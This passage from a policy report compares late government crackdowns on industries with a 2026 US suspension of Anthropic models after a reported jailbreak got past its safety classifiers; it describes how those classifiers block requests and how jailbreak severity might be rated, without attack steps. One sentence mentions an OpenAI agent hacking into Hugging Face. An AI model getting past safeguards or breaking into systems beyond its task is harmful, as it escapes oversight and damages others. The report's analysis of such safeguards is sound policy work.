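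Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the day of the order, it said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. When Anthropic later tested this, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

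These tests show that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but not how much more the same technique might have extracted with further effort. That uncertainty is the best argument for the government's alarm, because Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled humans. Only the safeguards protected the public from those abilities, and outsiders had found a way past one safeguard within three days.

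Anthropic bases its defence on how its safeguards work. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets only requests within that margin past the classifiers. A "universal" jailbreak would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's experts came to share much of the company's view, though they could not have known on 12 June how far the bypass went.

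The two sides also disagree about whether the government tried something milder first. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he refused (reproduced on the blog adendum2, 2026). Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the flaw and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Both accounts could be true, since a company might well refuse to withdraw a major product over a problem it considered trivial and had not seen documented.

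Given the evidence, a brief pause was reasonable while officials found out how far the bypass extended. The evidence gives less support for an 18-day pause, and it does not explain why only one company's model needed a licence if others could do the same things.

Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This history makes the suspicion understandable, but the government also restricted a model from OpenAI, a company it was on better terms with. It restricted that model by request and before release, so hostility may have affected how harshly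 the government treated Anthropic more than whether it acted.

### A new safeguard and several promises

The government's most concrete gain was a new classifier. Anthropic trained it with the government's help, and it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, in which case the classifier cannot have reduced the danger by much. The classifier is more useful if the government was right that the bypass could have led to something worse.

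Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. In its announcement, it added earlier government access to new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Some of this was already happening, since the company had worked with the government on testing for almost two years. The promises bind only Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke them or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

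The affair showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scale with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The examples in Amazon's report would score very low on the first criterion. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale in early June, they would at least have known what they disagreed about.

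The order also harmed security, because the people using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost access to it for two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the order hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the leading bodies that test frontier models, lost access to both models while it was evaluating them.

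### What users lost

Programmers pay for the new classifier, because it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published the rate, but an invented example shows why even a small one matters. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 99 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The number of harmless requests it blocks is

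999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000,

or about 100 for every harmful one. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so these users get a weaker answer rather than none.

The shutdown seems to have had little effect on programmers' work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) treats it as a natural experiment. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, normally records which model wrote each piece of code, so the study could identify developers who had been using Fable 5. It compared the change in how often projects accepted these developers' code with the change in a control group. It found that developers did not get more work done with higher-scoring models. A separate comparison of developers before and after ordinary upgrades, which involved no interruption, gave the same result.

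Many Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8. If they slowed it down for developers in the control group, the measured difference between the two groups would be smaller than the actual loss. The developers had also had only three days to get used to Fable 5. The study measured accepted code, not security work, where Mythos 5 was most distinctive. Still, it suggests that an abrupt shutdown does limited harm when customers can switch to something almost as good. Here the substitute came from the same company, so Anthropic must have kept much of the business. No tutoring company in China or gaming company in India had a legal product so close to the one it had lost.

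Other users went to competitors. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an independent blog post, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of models. Traffic is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models process.

| June 2026 | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | OpenAI | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
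| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

The post concludes that GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the customers Anthropic lost. The figures support a weaker claim. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but 1.6 of those points were a gain from the week of Fable 5's launch. Its traffic was still higher at the end of June than before the launch:

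24 × 0.191 ≈ 4.6 trillion tokens, compared with 32 × 0.176 ≈ 5.6 trillion.

The zeros for GLM are also misleading, since the post's daily figures imply that an older GLM model had almost 2% of the traffic in the first week. Most importantly, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the shutdown, at a tenth of Fable 5's price. A cheap and capable new model would have gained users anyway, especially on a service designed for easy switching. The shutdown probably helped it, but these data don't show by how much.

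### Foreign customers and investors

Foreign governments and companies learned that Washington could cut them off from a leading American model in an evening. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) reported panic in Europe about its dependence on American AI and delight among Chinese developers of open models. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might turn to home-grown models, though it saw no real European alternative. These reactions came from the first week, and the OpenRouter figures do not separate foreign users from American ones.

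Customers everywhere now have a reason to spend money preparing for the sudden loss of a model. Spencer Fane advises companies to address that possibility in their contracts and to make sure they can switch to another model. This expense will continue even if the government never issues another such order.

The effect on investment is harder to measure than in China, where researchers could study Alibaba's share price, because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had filed confidentially to go public. The research company FutureSearch used a financial model to estimate the damage. In its pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would be worth $627 billion after 90 days while the order was in force and about $720 billion once the government lifted it. Its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's judgements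 rather than market prices, but they are consistent with the harm one would expect, which is a greater risk of a very bad outcome with little change in the most likely one.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

The nearest precedent is Italy's action against ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI must immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy, then restored the service on 28 April after explaining its use of data more clearly, giving people a way to object to that use, and asking users to confirm their age. The American order three years later also led to a sudden suspension, a negotiated fix and a return within a month.

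David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), using the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Using difference-in-differences, they found that the Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Google searches and traffic data showed a rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, such as the anonymous network Tor. They concluded that people quickly found ways back to ChatGPT but lost working time finding them.

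Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and found less dramatic effects. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to what programmers lose without an AI model. Together with the study of Fable 5, the Italian research suggests that short interruptions have small or mixed effects on programmers after the first few days.

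People in Italy could get around OpenAI's block by pretending to be in France, because the block was based on location. In June 2026 the two models were offline everywhere, so this would not have worked. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, many would presumably have posed as Americans, as Chinese bitcoin miners disguised their location after 2021. The global shutdown hurt many more people than the order named, but it was also much harder to evade.

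### OpenAI's restricted release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the government had requested it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The risk analysis company RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the government approved a broad release.

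The order against Anthropic also changed OpenAI's behaviour, though OpenAI received no order itself and faced no stated penalty. It had seen Anthropic lose its best models two weeks earlier. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

The request affected OpenAI's customers less than the order affected Anthropic's. OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for a new release, while Anthropic's lost models they had begun to use. But Tech Policy Press notes that the episode left basic questions open, such as when a review begins, what justifies extending it, and what happens if time runs out.

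### The unpublished framework

The government finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It then showed the text to a group of large companies on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the government still had not published the framework in mid-October.

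The known details come from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, developers must keep the model in a secure environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. One source told Axios in September that the definition amounts to the government telling companies they will know when they are making a frontier model. The final text also had no procedure for publicly reporting incidents, although an OpenAI agent had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

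Open-weight models are exempt. This is backwards if the aim is to prevent irreversible harm. Nobody can recall an open model after release, so reviewing models before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, at least when they are as capable as the closed models that worry the government.

Secrecy may also favour the biggest companies. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that companies that have read the rules are better placed to meet them. Fortune reported that smaller developers were unhappy about their exclusion. Most of them do not build models capable enough to need a review, but a developer whose model is close to the unpublished threshold cannot know whether to prepare for one.

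### Licensing in practice

Four days after the June order, Kahn argued that the United States now had a licensing system for frontier AI and did not want to admit it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress later made the same case in detail, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) criticised the framework's hidden criteria. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the system "soft compliance". She thinks companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

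The argument is persuasive for the few American companies with the most capable closed models. The government has shown that it can remove such a model, warned companies that it might do so again, and decided when one of them could release its next product. The argument is much weaker for the industry as a whole because open models are exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, which would not be a concern under true licensing.

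Calling the system a licence also overstates how organised it is. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the standard, expect a decision by some date and appeal if it loses. The government now has much of the power of a licensing authority without those duties to applicants. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a clear statutory process, and members of Congress have proposed laws on the subject.

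### How far the comparison with China goes

The technology blog Interconnected calls these events the Great American Tech "Crackdown" and compares Amodei with Jack Ma. Ma criticised Chinese regulators shortly before they stopped Ant's listing, and Amodei published an essay on AI policy two days before the order against Fable 5. The blog's author puts "crackdown" in quotation marks and concedes that things in America are not as bad.

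The two governments behaved alike in some respects. In both countries, senior officials suddenly acted against a company whose leader had annoyed them, after years of encouraging the industry. Both governments used old or vague laws in new ways, and both relied on the target's cooperation. Alibaba waived its right to a hearing, and Anthropic thanked the administration for its partnership while its models were still offline. Zhang's account of China, in which regulation swings from lax to harsh, also fits the US administration, which in May 2025 had announced the repeal of its predecessor's export controls on AI as too burdensome.

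The parallel between Ma and Amodei is weaker. China's central bank had been trying to restrain Ant for two years, and the American order followed a report of a specific flaw. The timing is little evidence of the cause in either case.

China's campaign redirected investment across whole industries, while the American order affected two products for less than three weeks. Opposition was much more open in the United States. Within two weeks of the order, cybersecurity experts had protested publicly, legislators from both parties had demanded explanations and a customer had sued. The government said it withdrew the order because of Anthropic's progress on safeguards, so it is hard to know which of these forms of opposition, if any, influenced the decision. But American officials had to answer questions about the order, and Chinese regulators faced little such questioning.

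The aftermaths are more alike. Like investors in Chinese technology, American AI companies now cannot predict the next intervention. They depend on rules they cannot read and on a government power that no court has yet confirmed or limited.

### Late for the industry, early for the product

The order came late for frontier AI, which already had hundreds of millions of users, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days. *Quantitative Analysis* cites analysts at Forrester who thought the direct losses were limited because businesses had not yet built the model into their systems. The same order a year after launch would have done far more damage.

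The order was also late in a way that matters more for policy. Officials had known about Mythos's hacking abilities since April and, if the person who spoke to Reuters is right, had tested Fable 5 and cleared it. They could have delayed the launch with little harm to the public, but they lacked a procedure for doing so. The executive order allowed 60 days to create one, and the shutdown came on the tenth day. Collingridge's dilemma does not explain the failure to act before launch, since officials knew about the general danger and the technology was easy to control.

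Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames the government's earlier dismissal of AI risks. He told Politico, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that as a result the government had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the necessary experts. Khan worked for the other party, but the dates support him. Better preparation would have given officials a way to judge the report of Amazon's bypass and options other than switching the models off. It might not have uncovered the bypass before launch, since thousands of hours of testing had missed it.

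## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven sets of cases contain ten interventions. The first table compares what each government did and how far firms obeyed, and the second compares what happened afterwards.

| Intervention | Notice period | What it restricted | Chokepoint | Formal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, internet platforms (2020–22) | Little or none | Exclusive deals, acquisitions, online lending, foreign listings | A few large platforms | Quick at Alibaba, weaker elsewhere |
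| China, tutoring (2021) | Almost none, then a few months to wind down | For-profit tutoring in school subjects, grades 1–9 | None for individual tutors | Over 90% of registered institutions gone within a year |
| India, money games (2025) | Over eight months, but with no known end date | All online games for money | Banks and payment companies | Large companies closed within days |
| China, bitcoin mining (2021) | A few weeks at most | All mining | Power companies, weakly | Recorded share fell from 46% to 0%, partly through false locations |
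| China, online games (2021) | Two days | Play by under-18s | Large games companies, which need licences | Minors' share of playing time on Tencent's games fell to 0.7% |
| Australia, social media (2025) | One year | Accounts for under-16s | Ten platforms | 4.7 million accounts closed, but about 70% of account holders kept one |
| New York, short-term rentals (2023) | 20 months | Stays under 30 days with unregistered hosts | Booking sites | Listings fell from about 13,500 to under 3,000 |
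| Japan, reactors (2011–12) | None set; reactors stopped one by one | All reactors, until they met new rules | The plants | Complete |
| Germany, reactors (2011–23) | Almost none for eight, up to 11 years for nine | All reactors, permanently | The plants | Complete |
| United States, two AI models (2026) | About 90 minutes | Use by foreign nationals | Anthropic and a few cloud companies | Complete within hours |

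| Intervention | Evasion or displacement | Effect on capital | Industry structure | Later eased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, internet platforms | Investment moved to chips and biotechnology | $2 trillion off market values by March 2022, from all causes | Same large firms, fewer start-ups | Yes, in 2022; stricter again by 2026 |
| China, tutoring | Underground individual lessons | Leading shares fell about 60% | Two largest firms survived on other products | In tone, not in law |
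| India, money games | Offshore betting sites | Dream11's group lost 95% of its revenue | Legal industry gone | No; court case pending |
| China, bitcoin mining | Secret mining; machines shipped abroad | Equipment left the country | Slightly more concentrated for six months | Not in law; enforcement lapsed, then tightened |
| China, online games | Borrowed adult accounts; games without age checks | Two largest firms lost about $80 billion at one point over a 2023 draft | Licence freeze hurt small studios | Time limit kept; 2023 draft withdrawn |
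| Australia, social media | False ages; viewing without an account | None measured | Unchanged | No; higher fines proposed |
| New York, short-term rentals | Stays of 30 nights or more; some business to New Jersey | Hosts lost $197 million in a year | Hotels gained, small hosts left | No |
| Japan, reactors | Fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% of generation | 3.1 trillion yen a year for replacement power | 15 of 54 reactors have restarted | Yes, from 2015 |
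| Germany, reactors | Coal, gas and lower net exports | Nuclear operating profits fell 35% | No reactors left | Only a few months' delay |
| United States, two AI models | Older and competing models | Unclear; no public shares | Unchanged | Withdrawn after 18 days |

### Compliance is quick where few identifiable firms carry the duty

Reactor owners, booking sites, Indian gaming companies and Anthropic all obeyed quickly, and in each case the government knew exactly whom to hold responsible. Tutoring in China was at the other extreme. The three biggest companies employed just over 170,000 of the industry's more than 10 million workers, according to ThePrint, so full compliance by all three would have covered about 2% of the workforce. Liu and colleagues found that after the ban, search interest on Baidu fell slightly for tutoring institutions and surged for individual tutors.

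Australia's age limit for social media accounts is an exception to this pattern. Only ten platforms had to enforce it and they had a year to prepare, yet most children kept their accounts. The law required platforms to take "reasonable steps", which are hard to check, and the maximum fine equalled about two hours of Meta's sales. In New York, a short-term rental booking site only has to match a registration number, and its fines grow with every booking it gets wrong.

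The generalization therefore holds only if officials can check whether a firm has done its duty and the penalty costs the firm more than it gains by disobeying. Under those conditions we can be highly confident in it, because it held in very different industries and legal systems and has a simple explanation. But it covers only formal compliance, not whether a rule achieves its purpose. Booking sites complied in New York, yet the typical renter saved perhaps $52 a year.

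### Activity moves when its assets are mobile

Unlike reactor owners, Bitcoin miners could move their machines in shipping containers. But customers can move an activity even when companies cannot. Dream11 could not take its business abroad, but its players only had to switch to another website.

*Behavioural Reallocation after the Online Gaming Ban* (Banerjee and Banerjee, 2026) reports a survey of 3,000 adults in and around Delhi, Tamil Nadu and Maharashtra who had played online for money before India's ban. The share using offshore sites rose from 67.6% to 85.6% after the ban, a net gain of 539 people, equal to more than half of the 972 who had not used them before. By early 2026 the government had blocked more than 7,800 betting and gambling links, but operators can quickly replace a blocked address.

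The survey had no comparison group, and Banerjee and Banerjee do not claim that the ban caused the increase. Two-thirds of the participants were already using offshore sites, so the sample may lean towards committed gamblers. Business Today's *Real-money gaming ban backfires?* (2026) gives a different figure, with one in three users of the banned games shifting offshore. Neither figure shows whether people now gamble less in total.

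Mobile assets can also stay in a country after a crackdown. By the Cambridge estimate, about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining was still in China in January 2022. Money is easier to move than mining machines, but Rong and colleagues found little sign that venture investors simply moved their money out of China after the platform guidelines.

A better version of the rule is that activity moves when customers or owners can reach a substitute at an acceptable cost. We can have high confidence in the direction of that movement but only low confidence in how much activity will move. The bitcoin network recovered almost fully within six months, while at most a sixth of the income that New York's hosts lost went to New Jersey.

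### Token sales after July 2017

A study of cryptocurrency measures this kind of movement across borders more directly. In an initial coin offering, a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens, usually to buyers anywhere in the world. In a July 2017 report, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the tokens of one such project, the DAO, were securities, investments that American law regulates much as it does shares. The report created no new law, but its reasoning could apply to many other tokens, and enforcement actions followed.

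Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, tested whether token sales then shifted to Europe, where several countries offered looser or clearer rules. They counted sales in eight world regions in each month from 2014 to 2021 and used difference-in-differences to compare Europe with the other seven. Europe went from 2.6 sales a month before the report to 18.7 afterwards, and the average other region went from 0.5 to 2.7. The estimated effect is

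(18.7 − 2.6) − (2.7 − 0.5) = 13.9 extra sales a month.

Europe had not been pulling away before July 2017, and the gap opened soon afterwards.

This figure greatly overstates how many sales moved. Token sales boomed everywhere in 2017 and 2018, and the same percentage growth adds more sales in a region that starts with more. Europe had 109 of the world's 254 sales before the report, or 43%, and 1,008 of 2,022 afterwards, or 50%. If it had kept its 43% share, it would have had about 868 sales in the later period. The excess is 140 sales over 54 months:

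140 ÷ 54 ≈ 2.6 a month,

less than a fifth of the headline estimate. Europe's share of the money raised grew more, from 34% to 48%, but the data lack amounts for 38% of sales, and a few huge offerings dominate the totals.

The extra sales may not have come from the United States either. Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on North America and found a small rise of about 1.3 sales a month relative to other regions, though sales there may still have grown less than they would have without the report. Leaving out six European crypto hubs, among them Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Malta, cuts the estimate for Europe from 13.9 to 5.7. Friendly rules in those places could have attracted sales whatever the United States did. Sharma and colleagues make no strong causal claim and note that a project's recorded location may be only its legal address.

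Movement of this kind may also be temporary. *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, found that bans on token sales were followed by a short-term rise in low-rated sales in other countries, then a long-term drop. Together, the two studies modestly support the idea that mobile finance reacts to a foreign regulator within months, but they are weak evidence about how much capital a country loses for good.

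### Uncertainty can cost more than the penalty

Alibaba is the main example. Choi reports in *Alibaba investors collect US$39.6 billion in stock's best rally since January* that the company lost $228 billion in value between the halt to Ant's listing and the antitrust fine. Alibaba owned the newspaper that published the article. The loss was about 80 times the $2.8 billion fine, and Alibaba regained $39.6 billion on the first trading day after the fine. The $228 billion includes declines with other causes, but even the loss of roughly $66 billion around the two antitrust announcements was more than 20 times the fine.

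Cryptocurrency prices show a similar pattern. *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* found that markets reacted worst to news about general bans or securities law, and gained strongly on news of legal frameworks designed for cryptocurrencies. Investors evidently do not dislike all regulation. But a tailored framework is usually milder than a ban as well as clearer, so investors may have been responding to its leniency. Alibaba's investors also feared a harsher outcome, and nobody has separated the effect of that fear from the effect of uncertainty.

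India's ban and China's tutoring crackdown are exceptions, because the measures themselves destroyed the businesses. Within about a week of India's ban, companies and investors were writing off hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Vixio's *All Eyes On Supreme Court As India Online Ban Ravages Industry* (2025). They knew exactly what the law prohibited. New York's hosts knew the terms well in advance and still lost most of their bookings.

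It is fairly certain that uncertainty can cost more than a penalty when the state punishes a company's conduct but lets the business continue. Confidence that this holds for crackdowns in general should be low.

### Large incumbents survive better than entrants

China's tutoring ban led many prominent companies to downsize and most smaller ones to close, according to Qatar Tribune. New Oriental and TAL had the cash to start new lines of business, and during the freeze on games licences Tencent could rely on income from its older hits. Angela Zhang told Project Syndicate, in an interview that The Strategist republished, that the platform campaign seems to have entrenched the dominant companies. But state-backed funds and companies took stakes in some of their key subsidiaries, which gave officials more say over content and business decisions.

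Much of the damage to small firms is hard to see because it consists of firms that never open. Huang and colleagues found that after the tutoring ban, a city had 0.4 fewer new tutoring firms a month and 0.03 more closures for every 10,000 extra children. That is about 13 firms that never opened for each additional closure. The ratio may be too high, since a firm can stop teaching without cancelling its registration, but counting only closures probably misses most of the effect.

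India is the clearest exception to the pattern of large firms faring better, because size helps only when a firm still has something legal to sell. Its legal market for money games was worth $2.3 billion in 2024, according to Business Today, and the ban wiped out the largest legal operators along with the smaller ones. Offshore sites that had never obeyed Indian law gained instead. Germany's four nuclear companies were also large, and they lost every reactor.

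Small firms also fail more often in ordinary years, so some of their closures during a crackdown are normal turnover. We can have moderate confidence in the generalization for partial restrictions, but none for bans on a company's only product.

### Severe rules are often softened within a few years

Governments clearly relented in three of the ten cases: the American order, Japan's reactors and the Chinese platform campaign. The South China Morning Post reported that China's leadership promised in late 2022 to support internet companies as the economy slowed and the technology conflict with the United States intensified.

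Observers disagree about whether China's crackdown on tutoring has eased. New Oriental's shares rose by over 13% in a day after the State Council encouraged spending on education in August 2024. Trivium China (2024), a research firm, argued that month that investors were misreading the situation. It pointed out that small, dispersed tutors are hard to police, and that weak enforcement against them does not let a large listed company return to the business. Household spending suggests a small recovery at most. Caixin Global reports that school-subject tutoring fell from 14.6% of families' education spending in 2021 to 7.9% in 2022, then rose to 9% in 2023.

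Regulators can also tighten again after easing. In March 2026, Beijing's market regulator and other agencies summoned 12 large platforms, including Meituan and JD.com, over self-defeating competition, according to Caixin Global (2026). Enforcement against Chinese bitcoin miners lapsed and then resumed.

Elected bodies approved the measures in India, Australia and New York, as well as Germany's final phase-out, and none of those bodies has reversed course. The three clear reversals undid decisions by officials, who can withdraw a letter or close an investigation without winning a vote. With so few cases, this difference could be chance, and the Indian and Australian laws have been in force for a year or less. The evidence supports saying that late crackdowns are sometimes reversed, rather than often, with low confidence about when.

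### Notice, lateness and severity

All ten interventions came late for their industries, so comparing them cannot show what harm lateness does. They do differ in how much notice they gave and how severe they were, which allows some cautious comparisons.

New York's law was late and severe, and it ended most of the city's short-term rental business despite 20 months' notice, so a rule does not have to be sudden to destroy an industry. Hosts who could not meet the conditions needed a different law rather than more time. The notice mainly helped booking sites and travellers. We cannot tell from this case how much worse a two-day deadline would have been. India's ban gave companies no date they could plan around, but a national gaming industry differs from one city's rentals in too many other ways to serve as the comparison.

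Germany offers a closer comparison, because the same government closed eight reactors almost at once and gave the other nine up to 11 years. A court found the sudden order against the Biblis plant unlawful, while owners of the reactors that closed later could plan staffing and fuel. Notice reduced the legal and planning problems, but it did not remove the largest harm, which was air pollution from the coal plants that replaced both groups of reactors. The comparison is imperfect because the eight reactors were mostly older.

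Advance notice does not necessarily calm investors or change users' behaviour. China allowed a month for comments on its draft games rules of December 2023, but games companies' shares collapsed the day the draft was published. Australia gave a year's notice of its minimum age for social media, but the penalties were weak and most under-16s kept using it.

Across these cases, the severity of a rule and its enforcement seem to determine how much of a business disappears. The amount of notice affects avoidable losses, such as cancelled bookings or an arts school that fails because its owner also ran a banned mathematics school. This deserves moderate confidence, since no study has varied the notice period while keeping the rule the same.

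### What the comparison cannot see

Researchers and journalists mostly study crackdowns that cause visible damage. The American moratorium on funding for dangerous influenza experiments stopped work in a few laboratories and did not affect share prices, so economists have little to measure. Nobody can know whether it prevented an outbreak, or whether Germany would have had a nuclear accident after 2011 without its phase-out. These gaps make interventions look more harmful and less useful than they are. Hidden evasion has the opposite effect, because governments count the tutoring companies that close and miss the tutors who keep teaching at home.

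The ten cases also provide fewer than ten independent tests. The four Chinese cases began within a year of each other, under the same leaders and often with the same investors. Funds that sold gaming shares in September 2021 had just seen the tutoring companies collapse. Other shocks overlapped with the interventions, including the pandemic, China's property slump and, in the American case, the release of a cheap Chinese model four days after the shutdown. Follow-up periods range from three months in Australia's main survey to 15 years in Japan, so some results describe a first reaction and others a settled outcome.

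The most serious gap is the lack of matched cases, in similar industries, where a government intervened early. Zhang argues that Chinese regulators should have restrained the big platforms' acquisitions much sooner. She may well be right, but testing the claim would require comparing the same outcomes across early and late interventions.

Tamil Nadu comes closest to being an example of early action. It banned money games in 2021, four years before India's national law, though a court struck the ban down. In Banerjee and Banerjee's survey, 67.8% of former players in Tamil Nadu had used offshore sites before the national ban, compared with 66.7% in Maharashtra, which had no state ban. After the national ban, the figures were 83.0% in Tamil Nadu and 91.7% in Maharashtra. The smaller rise in Tamil Nadu might reflect its earlier efforts, including a state gaming regulator, or differences in players'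 ages and incomes. This comparison can't settle whether acting early works better, because it covers only one state that acted early, and that state's first ban was struck down.

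## When to intervene on frontier AI

Almost none of the cases involved early action, so the decision about when to intervene on frontier AI must rest partly on argument. Early action is certain to have downsides, but its benefit depends on a danger nobody can measure well.

### Does delay lead to a harsher crackdown?

The argument against delay has four premises: AI's harms become visible late, people come to depend on the technology in the meantime, a frightened government then acts bluntly, and an earlier rule would have prevented this. The cases support some of these premises much better than others.

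Harms often become visible late, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. This is more true of harms that build up through use, such as damage to jobs or to children's learning, than of dangerous abilities like hacking, which developers can test for before release. American officials knew about Mythos's hacking abilities two months before the June order.

The more people depend on a technology, the more disruptive it is to shut it down. Fable 5's users had had it for only three days when they lost it, while China's tutoring industry had more than 10 million workers when the government cracked down. But dependence also gives a government reason to hold back. If voters use AI every day and ministries depend on it, a long delay may be more likely to lead to no crackdown at all, even if the harm is serious.

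Fear can produce blunt measures. Germany shut eight reactors four days after the Fukushima accident, and the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes. But the American order may have been blunt because of poor preparation more than lateness.

The last premise, that early rules prevent late crackdowns, is the least certain. China had been trying to lighten pupils' workloads since 1988, and it limited children's gaming in 2019, two years before it tightened the limit to three hours a week. New York State barred most short-term apartment rentals in 2010. These rules did not prevent the later crackdowns, which came partly because the rules had failed. Early action therefore helps only if the rule works or officials learn why it does not.

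### The case for waiting

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should rarely write laws for a particular technology. Courts can already apply general law on fraud, negligence and contracts to AI. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to comic books and chatbots, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it.

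Dickinson argues mainly that legislators cannot know enough about generative AI. After at least a century of interest, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people. The evidence on generative AI is much newer, so a law about it turns a guess into a rule. He adds that the largest companies will shape any rules meant to restrain them, and that agencies find outdated rules hard to change.

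Early rules can also delay benefits. If a rule holds back a useful model for a year, some people will miss out on a treatment or a security fix. They will probably never know it, so politicians can easily ignore the losses.

The objection about big companies has some support from China, where fewer start-ups entered the platforms' industries after the 2021 guidelines. The preference for general law is harder to defend, because a court can make a company pay for a defamatory answer, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Keeping old laws doesn't guarantee restraint either. Dickinson has in mind judges who extend settled principles one case at a time, but in June 2026 a government department stretched export law to cover hosted AI models in a single evening.

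### Early rules in China and Europe

China regulated generative AI early. It published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final rules took effect that August. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launching a service that could shape public opinion.

Angela Zhang concludes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that these rules offer the public little protection, though they look strict. The state controls information tightly and is otherwise lenient. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little incentive to restrain them. American limits on chip exports weaken that incentive further, because they make China's leaders more anxious to catch up. In a summary of the paper on a University of Cologne blog, Zhang warns that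 by the time top policymakers see the full harm, it may be too late to reverse it.

That warning dates from 2024, and no AI disaster has tested it. The warning fits her account of the platform campaign, in which leaders were slow to learn of problems. She also thinks the market's reaction to that campaign made the government reluctant to regulate AI strictly. If she is right, a late crackdown on one technology can delay action on the next.

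The European Union also legislated early. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that deadline postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

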